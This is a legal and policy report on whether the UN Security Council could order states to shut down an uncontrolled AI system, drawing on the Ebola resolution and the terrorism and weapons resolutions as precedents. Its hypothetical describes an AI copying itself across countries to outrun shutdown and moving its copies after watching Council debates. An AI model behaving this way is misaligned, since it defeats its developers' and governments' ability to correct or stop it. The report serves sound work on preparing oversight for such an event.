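# Could the UN Security Council Act Against an Uncontrolled AI System?

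## What the Security Council can decide and order

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. UN members have given the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and, with it, the power to give orders that every member state must carry out, which the General Assembly lacks. The Council's powers come from the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that created the organisation, and the drafters had wars between states in mind.

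Suppose an AI system is running on rented computers in several countries. The company that built it has tried and failed to shut it down, because new copies start up on other machines faster than the company can find them. One affected government can seize the servers on its own soil but not those abroad, so it asks the Council to act. The Charter gives more guidance on what the Council could lawfully order than on whether its members would agree, how long they would take, or whether the order would work.

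### What counts as an uncontrolled AI system

An uncontrolled AI system is one that acts against the will of its developer and operator, who cannot reliably stop it. Researchers usually use the term "loss of control", but they have not agreed on what it means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common definition in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and found too little to base one on. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says control has failed when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. The *International AI Safety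 Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition: the system must be outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible.

The developer's test is too loose for the Council's purposes, since it covers models that are unpredictable but still easy to switch off. The *Safety Report*'s test is too strict, since it is met only when control is impossible to regain, and by then an order comes too late. This report therefore uses the two-part definition above.

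The first part, acting against the will of developer and operator, excludes misuse by people. A gang that runs a fraud with an AI agent, or a ministry that uses one for a cyberattack, has a system that does what its operator wants. If thieves steal a model and it follows their instructions, they are its operators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to a case in between, where someone deliberately designs or instructs a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that less human control would be good. That begins as misuse, and the system becomes uncontrolled once the person who released it cannot call it back. In the first hours, outsiders probably could not tell whether they were seeing misuse or an uncontrolled system.

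Military AI is a separate matter for a similar reason. A targeting system that an army deploys and can switch off raises questions about the laws of war, and it belongs here only if the army loses control of it. Some definitions of loss of control also include societies gradually handing decisions to AI until they cannot take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this as passive loss of control. This passive form may be the more serious problem, but it involves no particular system for the Council to stop.

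Experts disagree about how likely an uncontrolled system is. The *Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found early signs of the relevant abilities in existing systems, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and called loss of control "weakly plausible", which is their grade for the evidence, not a probability. Their evidence covers only systems available by mid-2025 and is, they say, a generation behind, so neither finding is much of a guide to the systems of late 2026.

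*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes stopping an uncontrolled AI system by targeting what it needs to keep operating, including data centres, networks and electric power. If the system is entrenched in several countries, this requires either coordination between governments or one government violating another's sovereignty. The reason to go to the Security Council is that a resolution can require governments to coordinate and, in the extreme case, can make lawful an intervention that would otherwise violate a state's sovereignty.

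### From a request to a determination

Any UN member can bring a situation to the Council under Article 35. If a Council member objects to discussing it, the Council votes on its agenda. That vote is procedural, so nine votes are enough and no permanent member can veto it. On 11 December 2017, China called such a vote to block a discussion of human rights in North Korea and lost, for the fourth year in a row (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2018). So a single permanent member cannot keep an AI emergency off the agenda. If the state that raised the situation has no seat on the Council, it may join the discussion but not vote, provided the Council considers its interests specially affected (Article 31).

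The Council's authority rests on Article 24 of the UN Charter, in which the members give it "primary responsibility" for peace and security, to ensure prompt and effective action, and agree that it acts on their behalf. The article also binds the Council to the UN's Purposes and Principles, the general aims and rules in the Charter's first two articles. In *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971), the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, read Article 24 broadly. It held that the article gives the Council general powers in addition to the specific ones in later chapters, and it relied on a 1947 statement by the Secretary-General that the Purposes and Principles are the only limits.

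The Council's strongest tools, sanctions and force, are in Chapter VII of the Charter. To use them, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Charter defines none of these terms. The relevant one for AI is "threat to the peace", and its best-known judicial treatment is in a criminal case.

In 1993 the Council used Chapter VII to create the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). One defendant, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to set up a court, so the tribunal's appeals judges had to decide how far Chapter VII goes. The ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995) held that the Council has very wide but not unlimited discretion under Article 39. The Council was created by a treaty, and nothing in that treaty makes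 it "unbound by law". The judges thought that aggression lends itself to legal definition, while a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept". A finding that such a threat exists must still stay within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter "at the very least".

That limit is loose, and the judges saw no need to tighten it, because the former Yugoslavia was plainly at war and Tadić had stopped contesting that a threat existed. No court routinely enforces the limit either. The ICJ has said it has no general power to review the decisions of UN organs, and the ICTY judges examined the Council's resolution only because their own jurisdiction depended on it. A government that thought an AI resolution unlawful would have to wait for a case that raised the question.

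Article 39 does not require a threat to the peace to have a human author. The threat only has to exist, whereas aggression needs an aggressor. Other provisions do seem to assume that the Council is acting against a state. Article 50 lets countries that suffer economically from enforcement measures consult the Council, but only where the measures are "against any state", and Article 2(5) forbids members to assist a state against which the UN is taking action. The Tadić judges described Chapter VII powers as coercive towards "the culprit State or entity". A government that opposed an AI resolution could therefore argue that the system presupposes a culprit. That argument looks weak, because those provisions deal with what follows when the Council has targeted a state, not with what may count as a threat, and the word "entity" leaves room for something other than a state.

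It is harder to say whether a threat to the peace must involve a risk of war between states. The Tadić judges held that fighting inside one country can be enough, and cited the Council's practice on the Congo, Liberia and Somalia. Those were all armed conflicts, so the decision does not cover an AI system that disables hospitals or payment networks without any armed fighting. The Council has since gone further, notably in Resolution 2177 of 2014, which found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. On the text alone, "international" may be the more demanding word. A system on computers in several countries easily meets that requirement, but one confined to a single company's data centre might not, at least until it does damage abroad.

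### Measures, from a freeze to the use of force

Article 40 looks like the quickest tool. To stop a situation from getting worse, the Council may call on "the parties concerned" to comply with provisional measures before it decides on anything stronger. These measures do not prejudice anyone's rights or claims, which would reassure a government worried about admitting fault. In the example, the Council might ask the developer's home state and the host states to freeze the accounts that pay for the computing and to preserve the system's logs. But the Tadić judges described such measures as a "holding operation", akin to emergency police action, and noted that lawyers disagree sharply over whether they are mandatory. To be sure that states were legally bound, the Council would use Article 41.

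Article 41 covers measures that do not involve armed force. Its examples include a complete or partial break in economic relations and the interruption of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". In 1945 that meant isolating a hostile country, but the words also fit a computer network. Gruetzemacher lists cutting or segmenting networks among the main steps for serious incidents.

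The list of measures in Article 41 is also open-ended. Tadić had argued that a war crimes court is nothing like an embargo, but the appeals judges replied that the listed measures are only examples. They read Article 41 as setting one condition, that the measures not involve the use of force. If it allows a criminal tribunal, it also allows an order to power down particular servers, stop renting computing capacity to particular customers, or pass technical records to other governments.

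The Council's orders would go to governments, because the Charter puts the duty to comply on member states. Each government would then have to give orders to its own cloud companies under whatever emergency law it has, and a country without such a law would have to find a legal basis quickly. The Tadić judges thought the UN could also carry out measures directly if it had the resources, and that it acts through its members only because it lacks them. The UN has no means of its own to shut down data centres that belong to others.

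Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces if the Council considers that measures under Article 41 "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The words "would be" allow the Council to use force without trying those milder measures first. The drafters expected states to sign agreements under Article 43 to provide troops at the Council's request. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, points out that no state has ever concluded one. In practice, the Council authorises willing states to use their own forces.

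For an AI system, this could mean a strike on a data centre that the host government would not or could not shut down, or on its power supply. In Gruetzemacher's most severe class of incident, the response includes shutting down critical infrastructure such as power and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. It is less clear whether a military hacking operation against the servers would fall under Article 42, which mentions only air, sea and land forces. One can argue either way about whether code that wrecks machines is armed force. The Council could avoid the question by citing Chapter VII without naming an article, as it did when it created the Yugoslavia tribunal.

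Once the Council has made a determination under Article 39 and ordered measures under Article 41 or 42, a host state cannot validly object that data centres on its territory are a domestic matter. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but its last clause exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The exemption covers only enforcement measures. According to the Tadić judges, provisional measures under Article 40 remain subject to Article 2(7), which is another reason not to rely on them where the host state is unwilling.

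### Who must obey, and how to tell an order from an appeal

Under Article 25, UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Article 48 lets the Council choose whether all of them must act or only some, which would suit an emergency where a few countries host most of the machines. It also obliges members to carry out the decision through the international agencies they belong to. Under Article 103, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. A government that cut off a foreign cloud provider might face a claim under a trade or investment treaty, but it could rely on Article 103 in its defence if the Council had ordered the cut. Article 103 does not override domestic law. A government whose constitution forbids the shutdown would still be obliged under international law to carry it out, and would have to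 resolve the conflict domestically.

All of this depends on the Council having made a binding decision. Resolutions often mix orders and appeals, and the International Court of Justice's Namibia opinion contains the test for telling them apart. South Africa had stayed in Namibia after the General Assembly ended its mandate to govern the territory. In Resolution 276 of 1970, the Council declared South Africa's presence there illegal and called upon all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa that were inconsistent with that declaration. Those who argued before the Court that the resolution was not binding said that Article 25 applies only to enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and that the resolution's wording only urged states to act anyway.

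The judges rejected both. Article 25 covers the Council's decisions without limiting them to enforcement, and it stands outside Chapter VII. If it applied only to enforcement, it would be superfluous, because Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding. Whether a resolution's language is binding depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked, and any other circumstances that help to establish its legal consequences. On that test, the judges found that the key paragraphs, one of which began with "Calls upon", bound every UN member, including any that had voted against them and those with no seat on the Council.

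So the verb is strong but not conclusive evidence of whether a paragraph is binding. If the Council states that it is acting under Chapter VII and "decides that all States shall" disconnect certain servers, there is very little room to argue that the paragraph isn't binding. If it "encourages" states to share information about AI incidents, it has made a request. "Calls upon" may or may not be binding. A government that wanted to ignore a "calls upon" paragraph on AI could point out that the Namibia opinion is only advisory and that the judges split 11 to 4 on the duties of other UN members.

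### The vote

On anything other than procedure, the Council needs at least nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. The Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although Article 27(3), read literally, requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The ICJ accepted this long-standing practice in the Namibia case.

| For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
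|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | Passes, even if all five permanent members abstain |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | Fails, one vote short |
| 14 | 1 (a permanent member) | 0 | Fails: this is a veto |
| 14 | 1 (an elected member) | 0 | Passes |

Drafts sometimes fail because they are one vote short of the nine they need. In December 2014 a draft on Palestine received eight votes, with the United States and Australia against and five members abstaining. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a page on a website about Council procedure, explains that the American vote was not a veto, because a veto is a negative vote that defeats a draft which otherwise had enough support. A permanent member that disliked an AI resolution could therefore stop it more quietly, without a veto, by persuading six other members not to vote for it.

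A permanent member can veto a decision under Chapter VII even when it has a direct stake in the matter. Article 27(3) requires "a party to a dispute" to abstain only in decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. The United States could therefore veto an order to shut down a system that an American company had built, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. Most of the companies that build the most capable models are in those two countries.

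Even under Chapter VI, the duty to abstain is easy to avoid. South Africa argued in the Namibia case that Council members who were parties to the dispute should have abstained. The judges answered that the duty applies only after the Council has determined that a dispute exists and that particular members are parties to it. The Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a "situation". It would very likely treat an escaped AI system the same way, because the state asking for help would want the developer's home government to help with the shutdown and would have little reason to name it as an opposing party.

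## The Ebola outbreak of 2014 and Resolution 2177

In September 2014 the Security Council determined for the first time that a disease outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. Nobody had started the outbreak on purpose, and there was no state or armed group for the Council to act against. This is probably the closest the Council has come to the kind of determination a government would want in an AI emergency. The resolution passed unanimously, but it imposed no obligations and embarrassed no permanent member.

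### From the first case to the vote

Ebola is a severe and often fatal disease that people catch through direct contact with the blood or other body fluids of someone who already has symptoms. *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) traces the West African outbreak to a two-year-old boy in the Guinean village of Meliandou, who fell ill on 28 December 2013. Guinea's health ministry reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, on 23 March 2014 (Wilson, *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak*). In April there were still very few cases in neighbouring Liberia and Sierra Leone, and confirmed cases in Guinea were falling. Cases rose sharply in all three countries in May, according to the academic website E-International Relations.

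On 8 August WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared a "public health emergency of international concern". Under the International Health Regulations, rules on the spread of disease that 196 states have joined, this formal status allows the Director-General to recommend what governments should do. *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (Burci and Quirin 2014), written by two lawyers then at WHO, explains that these recommendations are not binding, though a state that goes beyond them has to justify itself. Chan advised governments not to close their borders or suspend commercial flights.

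Three weeks later the presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea wrote to the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon. They wanted an international response to end the outbreak, and support for economies being damaged by trade and travel restrictions. Diallo (2018), in *The Ebola Pandemic as a Threat to International Peace and Security*, notes that they specifically called for a resolution.

| Date in 2014 | Step | Days since the previous step |
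|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Guinea reports the outbreak to WHO | |
| 9 July | Council members express concern in a press statement | 108 |
| 8 August | WHO declares an international emergency | 30 |
| 29 August | The three presidents write to the Secretary-General | 21 |
| 15 September | The Council puts off reducing its peacekeeping force in Liberia (Resolution 2176) | 17 |
| 18 September | The Council adopts Resolution 2177 | 3 |

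The Council voted 179 days after Guinea's report. E-International Relations' account gives 1,229 deaths by 16 August. On the day of the vote, Chan told the Council that far more than 2,500 people had died and more than 5,500 had caught the disease, and that both figures were vast underestimates (United Nations, *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)*, 2014). The final toll WHO reported in June 2016 was 11,310 deaths out of 28,616 cases (*Ebola Virus Disease*). Roughly three-quarters of the recorded deaths therefore came after the Council had acted.

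Most of the 179-day delay came before the affected states asked for a resolution. Their presidents wrote after 159 days, and the Council voted 20 days later. That was quick for a body of fifteen governments, but the UN's Ebola coordinator, David Nabarro, told the Council that cases were doubling every three weeks. At that rate, cases would have about doubled in those 20 days.

WHO could not have shortened the delay by going to the Council itself. Its Director-General has no formal way to recommend that the Council take up a matter, according to The Global Observatory, a website on UN affairs. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, suggested the emergency meeting, using the planned withdrawal of peacekeepers from Liberia as the occasion. The Secretary-General could also have raised the outbreak, since Article 99 of the Charter lets him bring threats to the Council's attention. Ban's predecessor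 had said in 2005 that he was ready to use that power for an overwhelming outbreak. An AI safety institute that detected an uncontrolled system would be in WHO's position, or a worse one, and would need a government or the Secretary-General to take up its warning.

The official record of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) lists the vote as unanimous. States outside the Council can co-sponsor a draft by putting their names to it. Power told the meeting that 130 states had done so, the most in the Council's history. The Global Observatory later gave the number as 134, which is more than two-thirds of the UN's members. Presumably a few more states signed after the meeting.

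### What the Council found and what it asked for

The Council determined that the outbreak's "unprecedented extent" was a threat to international peace and security. It did so in the preamble, the unnumbered paragraphs that give the reasons for a resolution.

In Resolution 2177, the Security Council explained how a virus could threaten peace. Liberia had had a civil war from 1989 to 2003 and Sierra Leone from 1991 to 2002, and UN peacekeepers were still in Liberia. The Council wrote that the outbreak was already undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries, could reverse their peacebuilding and development gains, and, unless contained, might lead to more "civil unrest, social tensions" and worse security.

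Liberia's foreign minister, Augustine Ngafuan, told the Council that even before Ebola his government had struggled to find work for young people, some of them former fighters. The disease then drew its attention away from reforming the security forces and controlling small arms, and the forecast for economic growth fell from 5.9 to 2.5 per cent. Two months later, the head of the UN's Ebola mission reported that the economy was forecast to shrink by 0.4 per cent and that 46 per cent of those working when the outbreak began had lost their jobs (UN Security Council, *Peace and security in Africa*, 2014). Government revenue was shrinking while the cost of the response grew. These conditions did not amount to a war, but they resembled those in which the region's earlier wars had started, and the Council had spent years and a great deal of money on ending those wars.

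Resolution 2177 does not mention Chapter VII. Burci and Quirin think that its determination of a threat to international peace and security points to Chapter VII as the legal basis, but they stress that the determination appears only in the preamble and that the Council took no enforcement action.

The thirteen numbered paragraphs, which set out what the Council wanted done, are mildly worded. Four open with "calls on", three with "encourages", two with "urges", and one each with "expresses concern", "commends" and "requests". Only the last opens with "decides", and the decision is to "remain seized of the matter", meaning that the Council will keep Ebola on its agenda. In the paragraph that mattered most to the three presidents, the Council calls on states to lift general travel and border restrictions, and on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the affected countries.

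"Calls on" can sometimes bind states, as the International Court of Justice found in the Namibia case, but almost all the evidence suggests that it did not in Resolution 2177. The Council did not cite Chapter VII, and it put its determination of a threat to the peace in the preamble. It addressed the same words to airlines, which are not members of the UN and have no obligations to the Council under the Charter. Power, whose delegation had proposed the draft, described it as a call for action.

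Diallo thinks the Council could in principle have turned the paragraph on borders into a binding decision under Article 25, though he doubts that it was ready to at that stage. In 2004 the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which the Secretary-General had set up to study new threats, had already suggested that the Council might use Chapter VII to enforce quarantines in cooperation with WHO. But the draft would probably have lost many of its co-sponsors, and perhaps some votes, if it had included an order to open borders.

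### The mission came from elsewhere in the UN

Ban, not the Council, set up the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), although people often credit the Council with it. He announced his decision in letters dated 17 September, the day before the vote. On 19 September the General Assembly asked him, in its Resolution 69/1, to take the measures needed to carry out his plan promptly. The mission operated under the Secretary-General's own authority and, according to Burci and Quirin, was neither a peacekeeping operation nor a political mission.

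UNMEER had its headquarters in Accra, Ghana, and worked in the three worst-affected countries. It coordinated UN agencies and other organisations on safe burials, isolating the sick and tracing their contacts, and handled much of the transport and supply. Its head, Anthony Banbury, told the Council in November that the mission had done in about 30 days what normally takes a UN mission several months. By then responders were isolating 55 per cent of known patients and safely burying 87 per cent of known victims. Banbury warned that these figures overstated progress because they left out unreported cases.

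So the UN could respond to an emergency within weeks without an order from the Council, because the governments concerned wanted the mission and its work was to provide help. The Council's own operational contribution was more modest. Three days before Resolution 2177, it extended its peacekeepers' stay in Liberia, where they ran an air shuttle to Accra and a radio station that broadcast advice on avoiding infection.

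### Borders stayed closed

Governments could easily vote for Resolution 2177, but following its call to lift restrictions was harder because opening a border exposed their own people to a small risk for the benefit of people in another country.

Between 9 March and 8 April 2015, about six months after the vote, Rhymer and Speare searched the web for the Ebola travel rules of all 196 states party to the International Health Regulations. They checked official government sites first, then travel and news sites, and wrote to embassies where the information was missing or contradictory. They found usable data for 187 states, about two-thirds of it from government sites.

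Of those 187 states, 58 (31 per cent) had exceeded or disregarded WHO's recommendations. Forty-three banned foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Eight demanded a medical certificate and six imposed quarantine. One admitted foreigners who had worked in the affected countries but not those countries' own citizens. Bans were most common in the Americas (15 of 35 states) and Africa (18 of 44), and only one of 53 European states imposed one. Some of these measures may have been lawful, since the Regulations allow stricter protection if no less restrictive alternative would achieve it.

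Four of the 58 were Council members that had voted for the resolution: Australia, Chad, Rwanda and South Korea. According to the United Nations account of the debate, all four representatives spoke against isolating the affected countries or cutting their transport links. Australia's ambassador complained that blanket border restrictions in the region were making it harder to fly in medical staff. Forty days later, on 28 October, Australia stopped processing visa applications from citizens of the affected countries, and it later extended the restrictions to other foreigners who had recently been there. The Australian government said this was not a travel ban. South Korea, whose representative had called for open borders, imposed a mandatory quarantine.

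The study is a snapshot, so it cannot show how many restrictions were already in place in September 2014 or how many governments dropped theirs because of the Council. It also measures compliance with WHO's advice, although the Council had urged states to follow that advice. *Provoking Barriers*, a paper on WHO's emergency declarations, found that close to 25 per cent of states imposed trade and travel barriers against WHO's advice in the 2014 outbreak, and about the same share did so in the swine flu pandemic of 2009, when there was no Council resolution on the disease. Ebola is far more frightening than swine flu, so without the Council the share in 2014 might have been higher. Still, it is hard to see much effect from the resolution in this rough comparison.

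*Provoking Barriers* also argues that declaring an emergency may make matters worse, because it alarms governments but carries no penalty for ignoring the advice. A Council determination, which is more alarming than an emergency declaration, could have the same effect. The governments that closed their borders may also have benefited. *Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions*, a modelling study, reports in its title that restrictions lowered the risk of importing the disease. If so, the Council was asking states to act against their immediate interest without legally obliging them to.

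States would have different interests if the threat were an uncontrolled AI system. The Council would want them to cut connections, and a government that feared attack would often want to do that anyway. The countries hosting the machines would be more reluctant, because they would lose computing services, income and perhaps hospital or banking systems that run in the same data centres, to protect people who mostly live elsewhere. Little in the Ebola case suggests that an appeal would persuade them.

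### How far the Council widened "threat to the peace"

On a wide reading of Resolution 2177, a natural event can threaten the peace simply by killing many people and spreading. On a narrow reading, the Council was worried about the virus because it might cause renewed fighting. Scholars have not settled which reading is right.

The wording of the determination supports the wide reading. The Council named the extent of the outbreak as the threat, not the unrest that might follow. Burci and Quirin note that this was the first time the Council had found a disease outbreak "as such" to be a threat to the peace. In 2000 it had debated AIDS in Africa and adopted a resolution, but avoided calling the epidemic a threat to the peace. In *A United Nations Security Council Resolution is Essential to Preventing the Threat*, Phelan, Gostin and Lucey (2014) made a similarly broad case, describing Ebola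 as a threat to food, housing, travel and trade across the region as well as to health.

Wilson also leans toward this view. He found six recurring reasons in the Council's debates for treating Ebola as a threat to the peace, and only one was the danger to peacebuilding in countries just out of war. The others were the complexity of the crisis, its economic effects, its effects on people's health and food, the risk of spill-over into other countries, and the interest of all states in stopping it. He connects these reasons to "human security", the idea that security means protecting people from hunger, disease and repression as well as states from attack. He thinks the Council had been moving toward this idea since the end of the Cold War.

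Yet several governments tied their support to the risk of conflict. France's ambassador thought that Ebola threatened international peace and security particularly because some of the affected countries were just emerging from war. Russia's representative warned in November that the disease could reignite dormant conflicts. The representative of Colombia, which was not on the Council, accepted that the outbreak could erode stability in some countries but still objected that it "cannot be characterized as a threat to international peace and security in general". Argentina voted in favour, but its representative insisted that the General Assembly, WHO and other UN bodies should deal with the causes and consequences of the epidemic.

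In *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2016), legal scholar Ilja Richard Pavone accepts that the determination was new, because the Council had never before treated a wholly natural event as a danger to peace. But he doubts that the resolution was as revolutionary as others claimed, since only recommendations followed from it. His doubt seems right, because governments are more relaxed about how they describe a problem when nothing binding follows. Some of those that accepted the wide wording in 2014 would probably have fought over it if the resolution had also ordered them to open their borders.

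Both readings leave room for an AI emergency. On the wide reading, a system that was disabling hospitals in several countries would qualify because of the harm and its spread. On the narrow reading, someone would have to show how the system could lead to violence, which may be easier than it was for Ebola. If a power grid failed and nobody knew why, the affected government might suspect a hostile state, and some of the governments involved would have nuclear weapons. The argument is weakest for a system that costs companies a lot of money in stable countries that trust one another.

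An asteroid on course to hit the Earth would be a purer test of the wide reading, because it has no human author and no recent civil war behind it. Lawyers who work on asteroid deflection have looked at the Council largely because the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in outer space, and a nuclear explosion might be the only thing strong enough to change the asteroid's path if the warning came late. The Council could determine that the asteroid was a threat to the peace and order or authorise the explosion. The state that carried it out could then rely on Article 103 of the Charter. An order would be the safer basis, since Article 103 gives priority to obligations under the Charter and a permission is not clearly an obligation. Deflection could also lead to conflict if it only half worked and moved the point of impact from one country to another. Shutting down an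 AI system could raise both problems, because cutting networks may breach treaties and may harm countries that the system had not touched. An asteroid would be more predictable than an AI system, though, because astronomers can calculate its path, quite possibly years ahead.

### Whether it helped to treat Ebola as a security matter

Banbury told the Council that its attention had been extremely important in mobilising political will and resources. He ran the mission and needed the Council's continued support, so he was not neutral. Pavone agrees that the resolution achieved its aim of attracting money and attention. Diallo adds that the Council brought publicity and drama that the General Assembly could not have matched, because people associate the Council with war.

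It is unclear how much of the response was due to the resolution. Before the Council met, President Obama had already announced that he would send 3,000 troops. By 21 November the growth in cases had begun to slow, and Nabarro mainly credited communities that had changed how they buried their dead and cared for the sick. The UN still lacked over $600 million of the $1.5 billion it expected to need by the following March. Researchers have not generally judged UNMEER a success, although the Council's involvement may have helped keep international flights going.

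Burci and Quirin doubt that enforcement under Chapter VII would have had much practical value, since an epidemic offers no "targets" for enforcement. Diallo objects that stopping epidemics takes years of work on health systems, which a body focused on emergencies and security will tend to neglect. A related worry is that when governments treat disease as a security matter, money moves from basic care in poor countries to the outbreaks that frighten rich ones. These objections carry less weight for an uncontrolled AI system, where the immediate need is to stop the system, and would apply more to the slow work of preventing another.

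The expertise the Council relied on in 2014 would be harder to replace in a crisis involving AI. Diallo argues that the Council avoided the charge of acting arbitrarily because it adopted what experts at WHO and Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, had already established. But Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, studied WHO's handling of Ebola and swine flu and concluded that expert bodies are awkwardly suited to the political decisions a crisis requires. Their decisions can look unjustified to both scientists and politicians. His remedies include "forced dissent" within the decision procedure. For AI, no international organisation has WHO's mandate to receive reports from governments and declare an emergency. The people who know most about an escaped system would work for the company that lost it, and other governments would have good reason to want a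 second opinion.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

An uncontrolled AI system resembles a virus in that nobody responsible for it wants it to do what it is doing. Resolution 2177 shows that the Council can find a threat to the peace without identifying a culprit, which answers much of the argument that Chapter VII requires one. But somebody built the AI system, and other governments will want to know who did and whether they were careless. The developer's home state may resist a finding that the system threatens the peace simply because it would invite claims for compensation.

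The lack of a culprit also affects what the Council can usefully order. Wilson explains that sanctions work by pressuring whoever is responsible to change their behaviour, and that military measures need a target that force can influence, but Ebola had no responsible party and no such target. He allows for one exception, a binding travel restriction that would serve as a public health measure, not a punishment. An order to disconnect servers would be very similar. This kind of measure would suit AI better than Ebola because data centres have addresses and power supplies, although finding the right ones could take longer than the emergency allows.

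Cross-border spread is the easiest point to establish. Ebola had reached five West African countries when the Council voted, and eight countries had had cases by 21 November. An AI system running on rented machines could spread to more countries than that in an afternoon. Counting its copies would be much harder. Contact tracing works for Ebola because people become infectious only once they have symptoms, but a hidden copy of an AI system may show no signs that it is there.

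The consent of the affected states made the Ebola resolution much easier to adopt. Their presidents requested it and their foreign ministers came to New York to support it, so nobody could call it interference. For AI, "the affected state" could mean the country suffering the damage, the country hosting the machines or the country where the developer is based. The first would probably ask for help. If the other two were equally willing, they could cooperate without the Council. A binding resolution would be needed for an unwilling host, and the only evidence the Ebola case offers on that is discouraging. The resolution called on other governments, which had not asked for help, to lift their border restrictions, and many of them ignored it.

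No government stood to gain from Ebola, and the virus did not adapt to what the Council was discussing. Either of these may not be true of an uncontrolled AI system. States might prefer to capture and study a powerful system, or might suspect that a rival was using the emergency to shut down their data centres. The system could also act against the Council. The Council debated Ebola in public for five hours, and a system with internet access could follow a similar debate and move its copies before the vote.

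The biggest difference is that no permanent member was responsible for Ebola. The United States drafted the resolution and sent troops, Russia sent a team of specialists to Guinea, and China sent supplies and expertise. Each could help without harming its own companies or revealing secrets. The developer of a frontier AI system would most likely be American or Chinese, so its government would hold a veto. The precedent would fit best if that government came to the Council itself, as the three presidents did, and asked the other members to help shut the system down. It would first have to admit a failure involving a model that one of its own companies had trained, whereas Sierra Leone's foreign minister could tell the Council that "Ebola was not the making of any of our countries."

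## Binding rules on terrorism and weapons: Resolutions 1373 and 1540

The Security Council only asked governments for help in the Ebola outbreak, but it had twice before ordered every state to pass and enforce certain laws. It did so under Chapter VII in Resolution 1373 of September 2001, on terrorism, and Resolution 1540 of April 2004, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Neither resolution singled out a country or set an end date for these duties. A similar resolution on AI could oblige governments to prepare for an uncontrolled system before one exists, for example by giving a national authority the power to cut off computing services.

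### Resolution 1373 and terrorist money

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York, Washington and Pennsylvania. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

The main duties in *Security Council Resolution 1373* (2001) concern money. The Council decided that all states "shall" prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts. States must make it a crime to wilfully provide or collect money for such acts, whether the person intends that use or only knows of it. They must freeze without delay the assets of anyone who commits, attempts or helps with terrorist acts, and forbid people on their territory to supply such a person with funds or financial services. Other binding paragraphs require states to deny terrorists a safe haven, prosecute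 them and help other countries' investigators. The Council called on states to exchange information faster and join the anti-terrorism treaties, but did not require them to.

Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, examines both resolutions as a new kind of lawmaking. Talmon points out that several provisions of Resolution 1373 were almost identical to those of a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that was not yet in force. The Council therefore imposed rules that diplomats had already negotiated on states that had not accepted them, which helps to explain how it could finish in 17 days. The sponsors also left terrorism undefined because they wanted a quick vote and UN negotiators had been stuck on a definition for years.

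That omission probably made the resolution easier for the permanent members to accept. Russia was fighting in Chechnya and China feared separatists in Xinjiang, and each could apply the word "terrorist" to its own opponents. The resolution also required little that the five did not already want to do, and nobody wanted to oppose the United States that month.

The Council set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, to monitor the resolution. The Council called on every state to report to it within 90 days, by 27 December 2001. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, noted that the Council could punish states that did not comply, with anything from economic measures to force. But that would require a new Council decision, which a permanent member could veto. The committee relied on reading reports and asking questions. Its first chair, the British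 ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, said he was surprised by how receptive governments were. They asked him practical questions about the work, when he had half expected complaints about the Council's role.

### Resolution 1540 and weapons in private hands

Resolution 1540 took much longer. US President George W. Bush proposed it in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003, and the permanent members then negotiated among themselves for months, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries, which made the danger of private suppliers hard to deny. The Council held an open debate on 22 April, in which more than a third of UN members took part, and adopted the resolution unanimously six days later.

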